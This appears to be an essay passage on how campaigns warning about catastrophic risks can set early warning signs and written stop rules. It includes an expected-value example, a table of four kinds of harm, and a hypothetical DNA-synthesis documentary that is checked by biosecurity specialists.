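A small chance of harm can outweigh a large chance of success. Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of lowering the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, and a 10% chance of raising it by 12 in 10,000. On average, the campaign raises the probability by 0.3 in 10,000 (0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 1). If the organisers noticed trouble early enough to avoid half the harm, it would instead lower the probability by 0.3 in 10,000 on average.

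The organisers should therefore first name the most likely harm, preferably with help from someone who dislikes the campaign. They should then choose a sign that would appear before most of the damage is done, and write down the result that would make them stop. The results in this table are examples.

| Harm | When it is likeliest | Early sign | Result that would stop the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
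| Acceleration | The hazard also offers power or profit | People quote the warning when they ask for money to build the technology | A government or large investor gives the warning as a reason to build faster |
| Instruction | Few people have thought of the hazard, or it seems cheap to create | Outside specialists who read a draft learn something useful to an attacker | Any one of three specialists objects to the draft |
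| Lost credibility | The forecast has a date and depends on one model | Independent teams get very different answers | Two of three independent teams reject the main figure |
| Organised opposition | A rich industry would pay, or one party has adopted the cause | New lobbyists, lost sponsors, a wider gap between parties | Half the sponsors from the second party withdraw |

The rule for instruction must be the strictest, because nobody can take back a published method. The other three harms allow time to react, but only if somebody has the authority to act. Rotblat, for example, could leave the Manhattan Project but had no authority to end it. Campaign staff whose salaries depend on the campaign continuing have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to stop it, so a funder or a board member should hold the written rule and receive the results directly.

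In the hypothetical DNA campaign, the most likely harm is that the documentary helps a buyer with bad intentions, because it tells four million people that suppliers don't have to check their orders. The organisers could show a draft to three biosecurity specialists and ask whether it would help such a buyer. If any of them said yes, the organisers would cut the passage or cancel the film, and brief the ministry in private instead.
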